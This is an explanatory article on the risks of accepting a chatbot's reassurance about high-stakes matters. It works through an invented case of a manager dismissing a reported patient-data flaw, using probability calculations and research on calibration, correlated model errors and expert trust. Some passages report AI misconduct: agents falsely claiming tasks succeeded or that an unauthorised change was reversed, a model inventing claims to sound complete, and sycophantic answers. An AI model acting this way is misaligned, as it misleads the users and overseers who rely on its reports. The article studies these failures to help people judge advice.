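# Relying on AI reassurance instead of expert verification in high-stakes decisions

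## What it means to take a chatbot's word that something is safe

A large language model (a model, for short) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. A chatbot is a product built on one. People now ask chatbots questions they used to ask a doctor or an engineer, and some of those questions are about danger, such as whether a symptom requires a trip to the hospital or whether a system is secure. The answer involves a high-stakes claim, meaning one that a costly or irreversible decision depends on, and the person asking usually can't judge whether it is true.

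In this invented case, a manager with no security training runs a small company whose software lets clinics book appointments. An outside researcher emails her that, while logged in to his own trial account, he downloaded another clinic's patient list by changing the customer number in the page's web address. He includes the steps. The manager pastes the email into a chatbot, adds that a release is due in two days, and asks whether this is really a problem. The chatbot answers in four tidy paragraphs that the risk is low because an attacker would need a valid account and would have to guess a customer number, and because systems of this kind usually check permissions on the server. It recommends monitoring the logs. She thanks the researcher and closes the report.

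Nothing in the story settles whether the researcher was right. He may have landed on a demonstration clinic full of made-up patients.

### Reassurance and verification

The manager got reassurance, which is a statement that a feared danger is absent or small, whether or not anyone has checked. Verification is a check that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. The claim here is that one clinic cannot read another clinic's list. A developer can test it by creating accounts for two clinics, logging in as the first and requesting the second clinic's list. The developer will see the list if the claim is false and an error message if it is true.

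This definition turns on what would have happened otherwise, and it is silent on who or what does the checking. So it gives nobody a licence to dismiss the answer merely because a chatbot produced it. Suppose the manager had pasted in a hundred such emails, half about real flaws and half about harmless quirks, and the chatbot had rated nearly all the flaws serious and nearly all the quirks minor. Asking it would then be a fair check in its own right, perhaps a better one than asking the company's only developer, who wrote the page. If it had rated almost everything low, the answer would be worth next to nothing. What she needs to know is the miss rate, the share of truly dangerous cases that an adviser calls safe, and she cannot read that off a single answer. (How much danger remains after a "low", the residual risk, is a matter of arithmetic that also depends on how many such emails describe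 real flaws.)

Reassurance can rest on verification, as it would have if the developer had run the two-account test and written back that the server refused the request. Her message could still have been false reassurance, a statement that something is safe when it is not, if she had tested the wrong page.

The manager chose to close the report. Given the same answer, she could have forwarded the email to the developer, asked the researcher for a screenshot, or left the report open until after Thursday. "The risk is low" does little damage when it is one opinion in an open file, but much more when it settles the matter. The clinics are harmed only if the answer is wrong and someone relies on it without checking further. Researchers study these two conditions separately, testing models to learn how often their answers are wrong and running experiments on people to learn what they do with the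 answers.

### How a model forms an answer

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model assigns probabilities to the next word given all the words so far, and builds a reply by repeating this step. Those words include what the user typed and a set of standing instructions that the provider puts in front of every conversation.

The probabilities come from training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text for weeks or months and adjust its internal connections until it has picked up the patterns. In post-training they refine it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike. Many recent models also write out intermediate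 steps before the final answer, which helps on hard problems. For the manager's question, those steps might well include the point that anyone can open a trial account, but they cannot include a check of her server.

It is tempting to conclude that a machine which picks one word after another can have nothing useful to offer about risk. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject that inference. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and the paper's account of error does not depend on next-word prediction at all. It compares two tasks: producing a valid statement, and sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and invalid statements into the right piles. Under its assumptions, and leaving out some correction terms,

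error rate of generated statements ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting valid from invalid statements.

A model can easily sort correct from incorrect text when there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling, so it rarely makes errors. It has to guess at facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

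We can learn little about the manager's question directly from the formula, because one of the omitted terms subtracts the ratio of valid to invalid answers, which leaves nothing of the bound for a yes-or-no question. But whether this company's server checks permissions on this page is the same kind of fact as a birthday. No general pattern determines it, and it probably appears in no training text. The chatbot supplied the general pattern that servers of this kind *usually* check.

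The chatbot did not answer that nobody could tell from an email. Kalai and colleagues attribute such failures to admit uncertainty partly to how models are tested. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model tuned to such tests learns to guess. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Bengio and colleagues judge that such fabrications have generally become less likely since early 2025, but that mistakes remain common on complex tasks.

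A chatbot's tidy paragraphs are not evidence that its answer is right or wrong. A human consultant has to put effort into writing a well-ordered assessment, so the reader can reasonably guess that some of that effort went into the substance. A model produces the same polish just as easily whether or not anything supports the content. Training can even favor polish over accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on those preferences learn to score well by sounding sure. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives an example, though it is a single anecdote. In a September 2026 session, Anthropic's model Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results along with three unsupported claims about the same project, all in the same tone. The user caught the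 claims by noticing inconsistencies and checking the source documents. The model then output a statement that it had invented them "to sound complete", but that statement was also generated text and no more reliable as an account of what had happened inside the model.

### When the model can run tests or look things up

Many chatbots can search the web and answer from the documents they find. If the researcher's email had concerned a widely used product, a search might have turned up a published warning and a patch. The clinic company wrote its own download page, so there is no published warning or patch to find. Search does give the user sources to open and read. Without them, she has no way to trace the answer back, a problem Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source barrier". They warn that even a model that can search may misrepresent the sources it cites.

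Tools that can act make a bigger difference. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out steps on a computer. With two test accounts, an agent could run the developer's test within minutes for a manager who could not have done it herself, and that would be full verification. This is the strongest argument for asking a machine. But the manager usually sees only a sentence about the test, and that sentence can be wrong in several ways.

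A chatbot that says it tested something may never have run the test. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), by Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues at the company Centific, compared agents' closing messages on 108 professional tasks with the results of rerunning each task's own grading program on the saved work. All five agent configurations made confirmed false claims of success. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues similar failures, including an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised change when it had not. The catalogue has a separate category, "False Assurance", for flawed or unverified work that an agent presents as sound.

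The test may instead have run on a different system. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. In the manager's case, the second error would be reporting a real refusal from the company's practice server as if it came from the live one.

The tool itself can also mislead. In one test from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search returned 20 documents without disclosing the limits of its result, and the answer to the user presented those 20 as all there were. Agents overclaimed much less when the tool's reply disclosed its limits. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations pairs of C and C++ functions, one version with a security flaw and one repaired, along with true or false notes from a program that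 analyses code. True notes barely helped, raising accuracy by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A false note that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing never lowered accuracy significantly, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it, whereas they mostly did not verify notes that a check was present. Having the model examine each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model; for a second, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. The study tested isolated functions rather than whole systems, but accepting a false assurance is the error that matters to the manager. If her company's scanner wrongly lists a permission check on the download page, an agent may well pass that on.

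### Terms for what can go wrong

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing it a decision it is not fit to make. The manager overrelies if the flaw is real and she closes the report because the chatbot rated it low. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, so someone can distrust a chatbot and still act on its answer because it is late and the release is on Thursday. They also name the opposite failure, underreliance, in which people ignore good advice because a machine gave it. If the chatbot had urged her to fix the page at once and she had dismissed the advice for that reason, the clinics would have been just as exposed.

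Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other information. The manager shows it when she accepts the chatbot's statement that the server "usually" checks permissions, even though the researcher's email, open in the next window, describes a server that did not. Liu and Gao recount that older research on automated aids distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the aid failed to flag. She would have made the second error if the email had also mentioned a second page, the chatbot had left it out of its answer, and she had forgotten it.

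Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. The manager asked whether this was *really* a problem and mentioned the release, so leaning towards the convenient answer would be sycophantic. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), one source of the tendency is again the human raters used in training, who prefer responses that agree with them.

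Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated chatbot that attached "90 percent sure" to a hundred verdicts like the manager's would be right about ninety times. "Low risk" describes the flaw without stating how likely that description is to be right. The evidence on models' calibration is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. Poor calibration matters more because readers respond to the wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on confidently phrased answers about 65 percent of the time.

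Framing is wording or context that changes an answer although the facts are the same. If the manager had asked how an attacker might exploit the page, the same email could have led to an alarming reply. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, measured this kind of effect in four models released by mid-2026. He wrote six business scenarios in which the data seem to show cause and effect but cannot establish it, such as faster report-writing at a firm that adopted AI while also improving its workflow. The models gave a specific reason for doubt in 91.7 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model, when asked for an academic examination, but in 6.7 to 18.3 percent when asked for advice to use at a management meeting. Nearly all the management-meeting responses that gave a reason came from the one scenario that openly asked how to judge the matter. In the other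 five, which asked for help with a proposal or an explanation, 1 response in 200 gave one. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", they raised the doubts in 71.4 to 100 percent of the cases where they had left them out.

The study has one author, used Japanese prompts and an AI judge that was also one of the four models, and was not about security. The academic prompt also included an explicit request to examine causal relationships, which the judge was scoring, so part of the gap may reflect only that request. That is little comfort to the manager, because the models produced the doubts for a user who knew to ask for them, and she does not know what to ask for.

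### Neighbouring uses

Suppose the manager had decided for herself what to do and asked the chatbot only to draft a polite reply to the researcher. The draft might be clumsy or contain a mistake, but her belief about the flaw would not depend on it. Drafting becomes reassurance when the text includes a verdict she did not already have, such as a line telling the researcher that the company has assessed the issue as minor.

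If the chatbot had invented a flaw in a secure page, the developer would have wasted an afternoon looking for it, but the search would have exposed the false alarm. A false "low" gives the developer no reason to look, so the error can go unnoticed until somebody downloads the patient lists.

Finally, the manager could have asked the chatbot for a test that other people can run, such as a short program that logs in with one account, requests the other account's list and prints the server's response. The developer can run it today and again after the release. The program may still test the wrong page, but she can read it to see which page it tests.

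## How much a model's assurance should lower the estimated risk

Before the chatbot answers, there is some probability that the researcher has found a serious flaw. An answer of "safe" should lower that probability, and Bayes' rule gives the amount from three numbers:

- *p*, the prior, is the probability of a serious flaw before the model answers. The manager puts it at 5 percent.
- *m* is the miss rate. Her model answers "safe" for 40 percent of flawed systems.
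- *s* is the share of sound systems for which the model answers "safe", here 95 percent.

These numbers belong to the invented case. Real miss rates come from tests in which somebody already knows which systems are flawed.

She can get a "safe" in two ways. Either the system is flawed and the model misses it, which has probability *p* × *m*, or the system is sound and the model gets it right, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *s*. The residual risk is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

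residual risk = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9025) ≈ 2.2%

It may be easier to picture 10,000 companies in the manager's position.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "safe" | 200 | 9,025 | 9,225 |
| Model raises an alarm | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,225 companies that get a "safe", 200 have a serious flaw, so 97.8 percent of the "safe" answers are right. The answer has cut the risk by more than half, but a sticker reading "safe" on every system would already be right 95 percent of the time. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, explained that the probability that a particular medical test result is right depends on the prior as well as on how often the test is right about sick people and about healthy people.

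*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule in terms of odds. The odds after the answer equal the odds before it times a likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the answer is as evidence. The manager starts at odds of 1 to 19. An answer of "safe" multiplies them by *m*/*s*, or 0.42. An alarm would multiply them by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and raise her estimated risk from 5 percent to 39 percent. This model's alarms are much stronger evidence than its assurances because it seldom raises an alarm about a sound system but often misses a flawed system.

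The prior matters as much as the model does, and it can change quickly. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 5 percent of the security reports curl received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July. Less than a year later, in *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that junk reports were no longer a problem. He describes one batch of findings in which 11 percent were vulnerabilities, which he says is lower than the year's average. With a prior of 11 percent, the manager's "safe" answer would still leave a 4.9 percent risk, about the same as her risk under the old prior before she asked anyone.

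### The break-even miss rate

Suppose a serious flaw would lead to a breach costing $10 million, and a $20,000 expert review would prevent it. Even after the model answers "safe", the expected loss from skipping the review is 2.2 percent of $10 million, or about $217,000, which is more than ten times the cost of the review.

The $20,000 review breaks even when the residual risk falls to $20,000 / $10 million, or 0.2 percent. Nixon and colleagues review a rule that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out for treatment decisions. It sets the threshold at 1/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the extra cost of wrongly doing nothing divided by the extra cost of wrongly acting. Skipping the review of a flawed system costs the manager $9.98 million more than reviewing it, and reviewing a sound one costs $20,000 more than leaving it alone, so *r* is 499 and the threshold is 1/500, which is also 0.2 percent.

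Few managers can put a price on a breach. For such cases, Nixon and colleagues suggest reversing the rule and computing (1 − *p*)/*p* from the current probability, *p*. At 2.2 percent, this is 45, so the manager only has to decide whether leaving a flawed system unreviewed is at least 45 times as bad as paying for a needless review.

To find how good the model would have to be, set the residual risk equal to the threshold *t* and solve for the miss rate:

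break-even *m* = *t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*)*s*/*p* = 0.002/0.998 × 0.9025/0.05 ≈ 3.6%

Even if the chatbot caught 95 of every 100 serious flaws, the review would still be worth paying for when the chatbot reported none. If it did report one, the case for a review would be stronger. With these numbers, the manager should pay for the review whatever the chatbot answers.

### A leading question

Suppose the manager's slanted question makes the model more likely to reassure her, so that it answers "safe" for 98 percent of sound systems and 80 percent of flawed ones. A "safe" answer then lowers her estimated risk only from 5 percent to 4.1 percent, even though it may match the answer to a neutral question word for word.

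Some evidence supports modelling the effect as a shift in both rates. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that reassuring context made models less likely to flag code and alarming context made them more likely to, but neither made them better at telling flawed code from sound code. The false notes in Liu and Gao's experiment show that the reassuring wording can come from somewhere other than the user.

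### Asking a second model

A manager might paste the email into a second chatbot. If it has the same two rates as the first and errs independently of it, she can square both rates in the formula, and two "safe" answers lower the estimated risk to 0.9 percent. That is still well above the threshold of 0.2 percent, and she would need four independent "safe" answers to get below it. If the second model errs on exactly the same cases as the first, the estimate stays at 2.2 percent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about agreement among human experts.

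Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

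*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a newer paper, tested three models close to the current frontier: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses was better, on pairs with a trusted answer. On one dataset of 400 pairs, each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the paper's measure, their three votes carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. On a second dataset, about safety, the models were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time.

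We can put that correlation into the manager's case, though judging responses is a different task from assessing a security report. The probability that both models miss a flaw becomes

*m*² + 0.56 × *m*(1 − *m*) = 0.16 + 0.13 ≈ 0.29

instead of 0.16. With the same correlation on sound systems, two "safe" answers leave about 1.6 percent. The second opinion is worth having, but it delivers less than half of the reduction that independent errors would have given.

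Agreement between models is also harder to interpret here because her question has only two possible answers, "safe" and "not safe", so every model that misses the flaw gives the same wrong answer. On an arithmetic problem, models can go wrong in many ways, so several of them reaching the same number is good evidence for it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a version of this as a theorem. If the errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, agreement above one third is enough, under the paper's assumptions, to show that the leading answer is right. If the errors all fall on one wrong answer, as they must on her question, even unanimous agreement doesn't show this.

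Panels of models do work in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers to reasoning problems better than models built to grade the reasoning step by step, provided the panel's errors differ enough. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and those of small open models correlated at only 0.07. But the small models were also much less accurate, and on the first dataset a mixed panel's vote scored 91.5 percent, below the 93.3 percent of the three frontier models. People may be a better source of opinions with different errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

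### Asking the same model again

Suppose the manager responds to an alarm by pasting the email into a new chat, because the release is on Thursday. She asks up to three times in all and stops at the first "safe". If the answers are independent, a flawed system now gets a "safe" with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, and a sound one almost always does. The residual risk after a "safe" is then about 4.0 percent, averaged over everyone who follows this rule, but it is much higher for some of them. For a manager who got an alarm and then a "safe", the risk given both answers is 21 percent. If she forgets the alarm and counts only the "safe", she will estimate the risk at 2.2 percent.

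She could make better use of the same three questions by deciding in advance to send the email to an expert if even one answer raises an alarm. Three "safe" answers would then lower the estimated risk to 0.4 percent, again if the answers are independent.

Repeated runs of a model are not independent. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran an identical security scan ten times on one version of Pillow, an image-processing library, and 93.1 percent of 8,115 candidate flaws got the same verdict every time. To the extent that a model repeats itself, asking again makes no difference, and the results under both rules move back towards 2.2 percent. The minority of unstable verdicts still matters, because a typical run reported one of five vulnerabilities, while the ten runs together reported four. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results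 over three identical runs, and some were close to a coin flip.

Models probably change their answers mostly on close calls. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an AI judge under identical conditions and 21.2 percent of its verdicts on individual prompts changed, but the two models it was comparing were almost evenly matched. Models are steadier on ordinary security questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put 270 real users' questions to five models ten times each, and GPT 5.5 answered 97 percent of them consistently by the study's measure. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 gave two highly rated answers about whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection, makes a site safe. They contradicted each other on what HTTPS guarantees, and a user who asks only once has no way to know that the other answer exists.

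### Claims that a flaw exists and claims that none does

The researcher's email describes a flaw and gives steps to reproduce it, which the developer can follow herself. If another clinic's patient list appears on her screen, the flaw is confirmed, regardless of how often the researcher is right. If her test takes an hour and costs $100, skipping it because a chatbot said "safe" makes sense only if the chatbot's miss rate is below about 0.02 percent, and no chatbot is likely to be that reliable.

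Claims of this kind are often wrong, but checking exposes the errors. The curl team checked the 45 findings in Stenberg's batch and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs with no security impact and three not to be bugs at all. The proposed fix for one finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about. Checking also takes effort, and the volume of junk reports led the project to close its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February 2026.

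The assurance "There is no flaw" gives the developer no steps to follow. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. He mentions that he used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password is safe, since somebody may guess it tomorrow.

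A mathematical proof provides stronger assurance than observation, but it depends on assumptions about what attackers can do. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core whose developers proved that information could flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a processor weakness that violated the proven property.

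What a claim of absence is worth therefore depends on the search behind it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares finding bugs to fishing with a net, and an empty net is poor evidence about fish small enough to slip through the mesh. In the manager's terms, suppose a search would find a share *c* of serious flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the residual risk is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

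If the risk of a flaw starts at 5 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 0.5 percent if the search would catch 90 percent of flaws, and to 2.6 percent if it would catch half. Without a search, the risk stays at 5 percent. A chatbot that has read only the email has not searched the server, so its "safe" is evidence only to the extent that it reflects how such reports usually turn out. If the chatbot has run a test, the manager should ask what the test covered.

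A narrow claim that a problem is absent can be nearly as testable as a claim that one is present. For example, there is little to check in the claim "A trial account cannot download another clinic's list from this page", and the two-account test covers most of it. "The system is secure" is harder to test because it covers every page and every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

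### When acting on the answer is rational

The manager should pay for the expert's review because her prior estimate of the risk is high, the potential loss is large and the expert is available. If any of these conditions changes, following the chatbot can be the right decision.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* recounts a model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how to derive both thresholds from the accuracy of the test. If we count the chatbot as a free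 test and the expert review as the treatment, the manager's thresholds are about 0.017 percent and 0.47 percent.

Within that band, the model's answer can change her decision. Suppose the email were vague and came from somebody who sends hundreds of them, and her prior were 0.4 percent. Before she asks the model, her expected loss is $40,000, so she should buy the review. A "safe" answer lowers the expected loss to about $17,000, which is less than the fee, so she should skip the review. Insisting on an expert anyway would be a mistake, the underreliance that Ibrahim and colleagues warn about.

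A smaller loss has the same effect. Suppose the page exposed only clinic names and opening hours, and the worst outcome cost $500,000. At the original 5 percent prior, the expected loss would be $25,000 before the model's answer and about $11,000 after it, so she should again follow the model.

The case for using the model is strongest when experts are scarce, because each review they do leaves less time for others. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May of that year that security reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was working more than ever before. Suppose an expert had to cover the 10,000 companies in the table but had time for only 775 reviews. If she chose companies at random, she would find about 39 of the 500 serious flaws. If she reviewed the 775 that the model flagged, she would find 300. She would still miss 200 flaws,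 but reviewing the flagged companies would be by far the best use of her time.

Actual models may also be much better than the invented one. In the study by Kim, Wu and colleagues, GPT 5.5 scored at least 7 out of 10 on 98 percent of the questions. The questions that people had put to chatbots included some as direct as whether a shopping app is safe. AI judges assigned the scores using checklists of what a good answer should contain. The scores don't measure how often a model's answers described something dangerous as safe, so the other 2 percent is not a miss rate. Still, asking a model is a reasonable choice for someone whose realistic alternative is a guess or a forum post.

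### What the manager would have to know

The calculation assumes that every serious flaw leads to a breach and that the review always prevents it. Neither is true, but the review would be worth its $20,000 fee even if only one serious flaw in four led to a breach and the review caught 70 percent of serious flaws. It would then save about $38,000 on average. The calculation also treats a $10 million loss as exactly 500 times as bad as a $20,000 fee, although a small company might not survive the loss. It also leaves out the patients' losses, unless she includes them in the $10 million.

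The same evidence must not count in both the prior and the model's answer. If the manager set her prior at 5 percent because the email looked amateurish, and the model answered "safe" for the same reason, part of the drop to 2.2 percent comes from counting the email's appearance twice.

She most needs to know the miss rate, and she doesn't. For a single answer, the formula needs only her average estimate of it. If every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely to her, the average would be 50 percent and the residual risk 2.7 percent. But her uncertainty makes it very hard to justify skipping the review. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the model misses only 1 percent of flaws, but allows a 10 percent chance that it misses 40 percent. Her average is then 4.9 percent, which is above the break-even rate of 3.6 percent, so she should still pay the expert.

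She could try to measure the model's miss rate. A model that misses 3.6 percent of flaws would catch 82 known flaws in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so catching all 82 would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is lower. She would need 82 confirmed security reports about software like hers, and she would have to paste them in with the same wording and mention of a deadline. Catching every flaw in published code would be much weaker evidence of how the model handles an email describing a server it has never seen.

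## How a person without expertise can judge an adviser

The manager can't measure her chatbot's miss rate, but she can't measure her doctor's either, and she still takes the doctor's advice. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks what makes this trust reasonable. He imagines a layperson who has not done and could not do the research behind a claim, and who cannot assess the expert's reasons or perhaps even understand them. He argues that her belief can still be rational because she can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons.

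Hardwig also argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because someone who insisted on settling every question personally would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree has a real problem, but Hardwig thinks he should not solve it by reading a little and diagnosing himself.

Hardwig allows people to trust answers they can't assess, but the chain of trust must end with someone who holds the evidence. If the manager made a mistake, it was trusting an answer that didn't fully meet this condition. For the claim that flaws of this kind can be serious, the chain runs from the chatbot through its training text to people who investigated such flaws. For the claim that her own server checks permissions, the chain stops at the chatbot, because nobody has inspected the server. Hardwig would believe a service station attendant who checked his oil and said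 it was fine, although he wouldn't call the attendant an expert. The attendant has checked the oil, whereas a chatbot trained on a great deal of text about engines has not.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig concedes that a layperson has no method of her own for settling a dispute among experts. The manager faces such a dispute, since the researcher reports a serious flaw and the chatbot rates it low. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with an extensive store of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He describes five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge which of two disagreeing advisers has more expertise: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, the advisers' credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

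An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, because only other experts can assess most of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something by watching two experts debate. If one side answers every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can also give. With a chatbot, even the pattern of replies is weak evidence, because it can usually produce a fluent rebuttal for whichever side the manager asks it to defend. The manager has a better way to check the researcher's claim. She can't judge his reasoning about access control, but she can watch the developer follow his steps and see whose patient list appears.

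For agreement, Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion counts. Suppose one adviser has called the page safe. A second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if

P(second agrees | first says "safe", page is safe) > P(second agrees | first says "safe", page is flawed).

A second adviser who agrees with the first 80 percent of the time regardless of the facts adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand devoted followers who agree with their guru. The manager risks getting this kind of agreement if she pastes one chatbot's verdict into another and asks whether it is right. Models share many of their errors even when neither is given the other's answer. Human experts share errors too, and Goldman notes that people in one field have often learned from the same authorities. The developer's agreement would count for more if she had run the two-account test, because the server's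 response could have shown her that the chatbot was wrong.

Credentials are a kind of advance agreement, in which established authorities certify that a trainee has mastered what they consider fundamental to the field. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is a published test score, perhaps on an exam that human professionals also take. Examiners rely on their experience that people who can answer the questions can usually do related work that the exam leaves out. The same inference needs separate evidence for a model, which may answer the questions well but fail at a task a junior employee finds easy. Credentials can also mislead about people. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but little scientific evidence of expertise.

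The other advisers in the story have more obvious interests than the chatbot. The consultant who would charge $20,000 for a review has a reason to make it seem necessary, the developer wrote the page, and the researcher may hope for a reward. Such interests matter. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The chatbot collects no fee and has no release deadline on Thursday, but its provider gains when satisfied users return. The manager is also badly placed to notice sycophancy, because it produces the answer she hoped for. She can ask a consultant who pays him, and Hardwig observes that such questions matter more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, who can test the argument itself.

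Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice never learns how they make them. The evidence is stronger when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then less likely, and "safe or not safe" has only two. A model that correctly names the exact line of code where a check is missing has therefore given better evidence of its competence than one that has called twenty pages safe without anything going wrong.

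A chatbot's track record is easier to test than a consultant's, because anyone can give a chatbot a hundred old cases in an afternoon, and few consultants would agree to that. But the results apply only to the version tested, which the provider may replace the next month, and to the kinds of question and wording used in the test. Even with these limits, such a record is usually better than what is available for a human expert. As Goldman notes, jurors have no opportunity to collect the past results of the experts who testify before them. A consultant's former clients may also never discover what she missed.

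### Why a clear answer can end the inquiry

The manager applied none of these tests. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't assume she was lazy or gullible. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a signal that they have thought enough about something. He proposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. Confusion prompts people to keep investigating, and they move on when a matter feels clear.

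Trusting an answer because it is easy to understand is often sensible. Nguyen cites studies in which people believed statements more readily when the font was easier to read. Nguyen also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, which concludes that this kind of trust is useful when most of the statements a person meets are true, and more useful the larger that majority is. A manager who has had hundreds of good answers from a chatbot about spreadsheets and contracts has reasonably learned to stop inquiring once an answer makes sense. She may do the same with a question about a server that the chatbot has never had access to.

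Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets of bureaucracies. He argues that it is easier to make a system of thought *feel* clear if it doesn't also have to be accurate, because awkward details can be left out. He extends the point to settings where nobody means to deceive. A chatbot that developers have tuned towards answers people like would be one such setting. People can unlearn the habit of trusting what feels clear if their mistakes become obvious, as when a bridge falls down, but a false "low risk" may go uncorrected for years. Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and he did not test it on chatbots.

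Better experimental evidence exists for a related weakness, the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, their participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after explaining than before. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

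*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people are especially prone to overestimate their understanding of something when somebody explains it to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this may happen because people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

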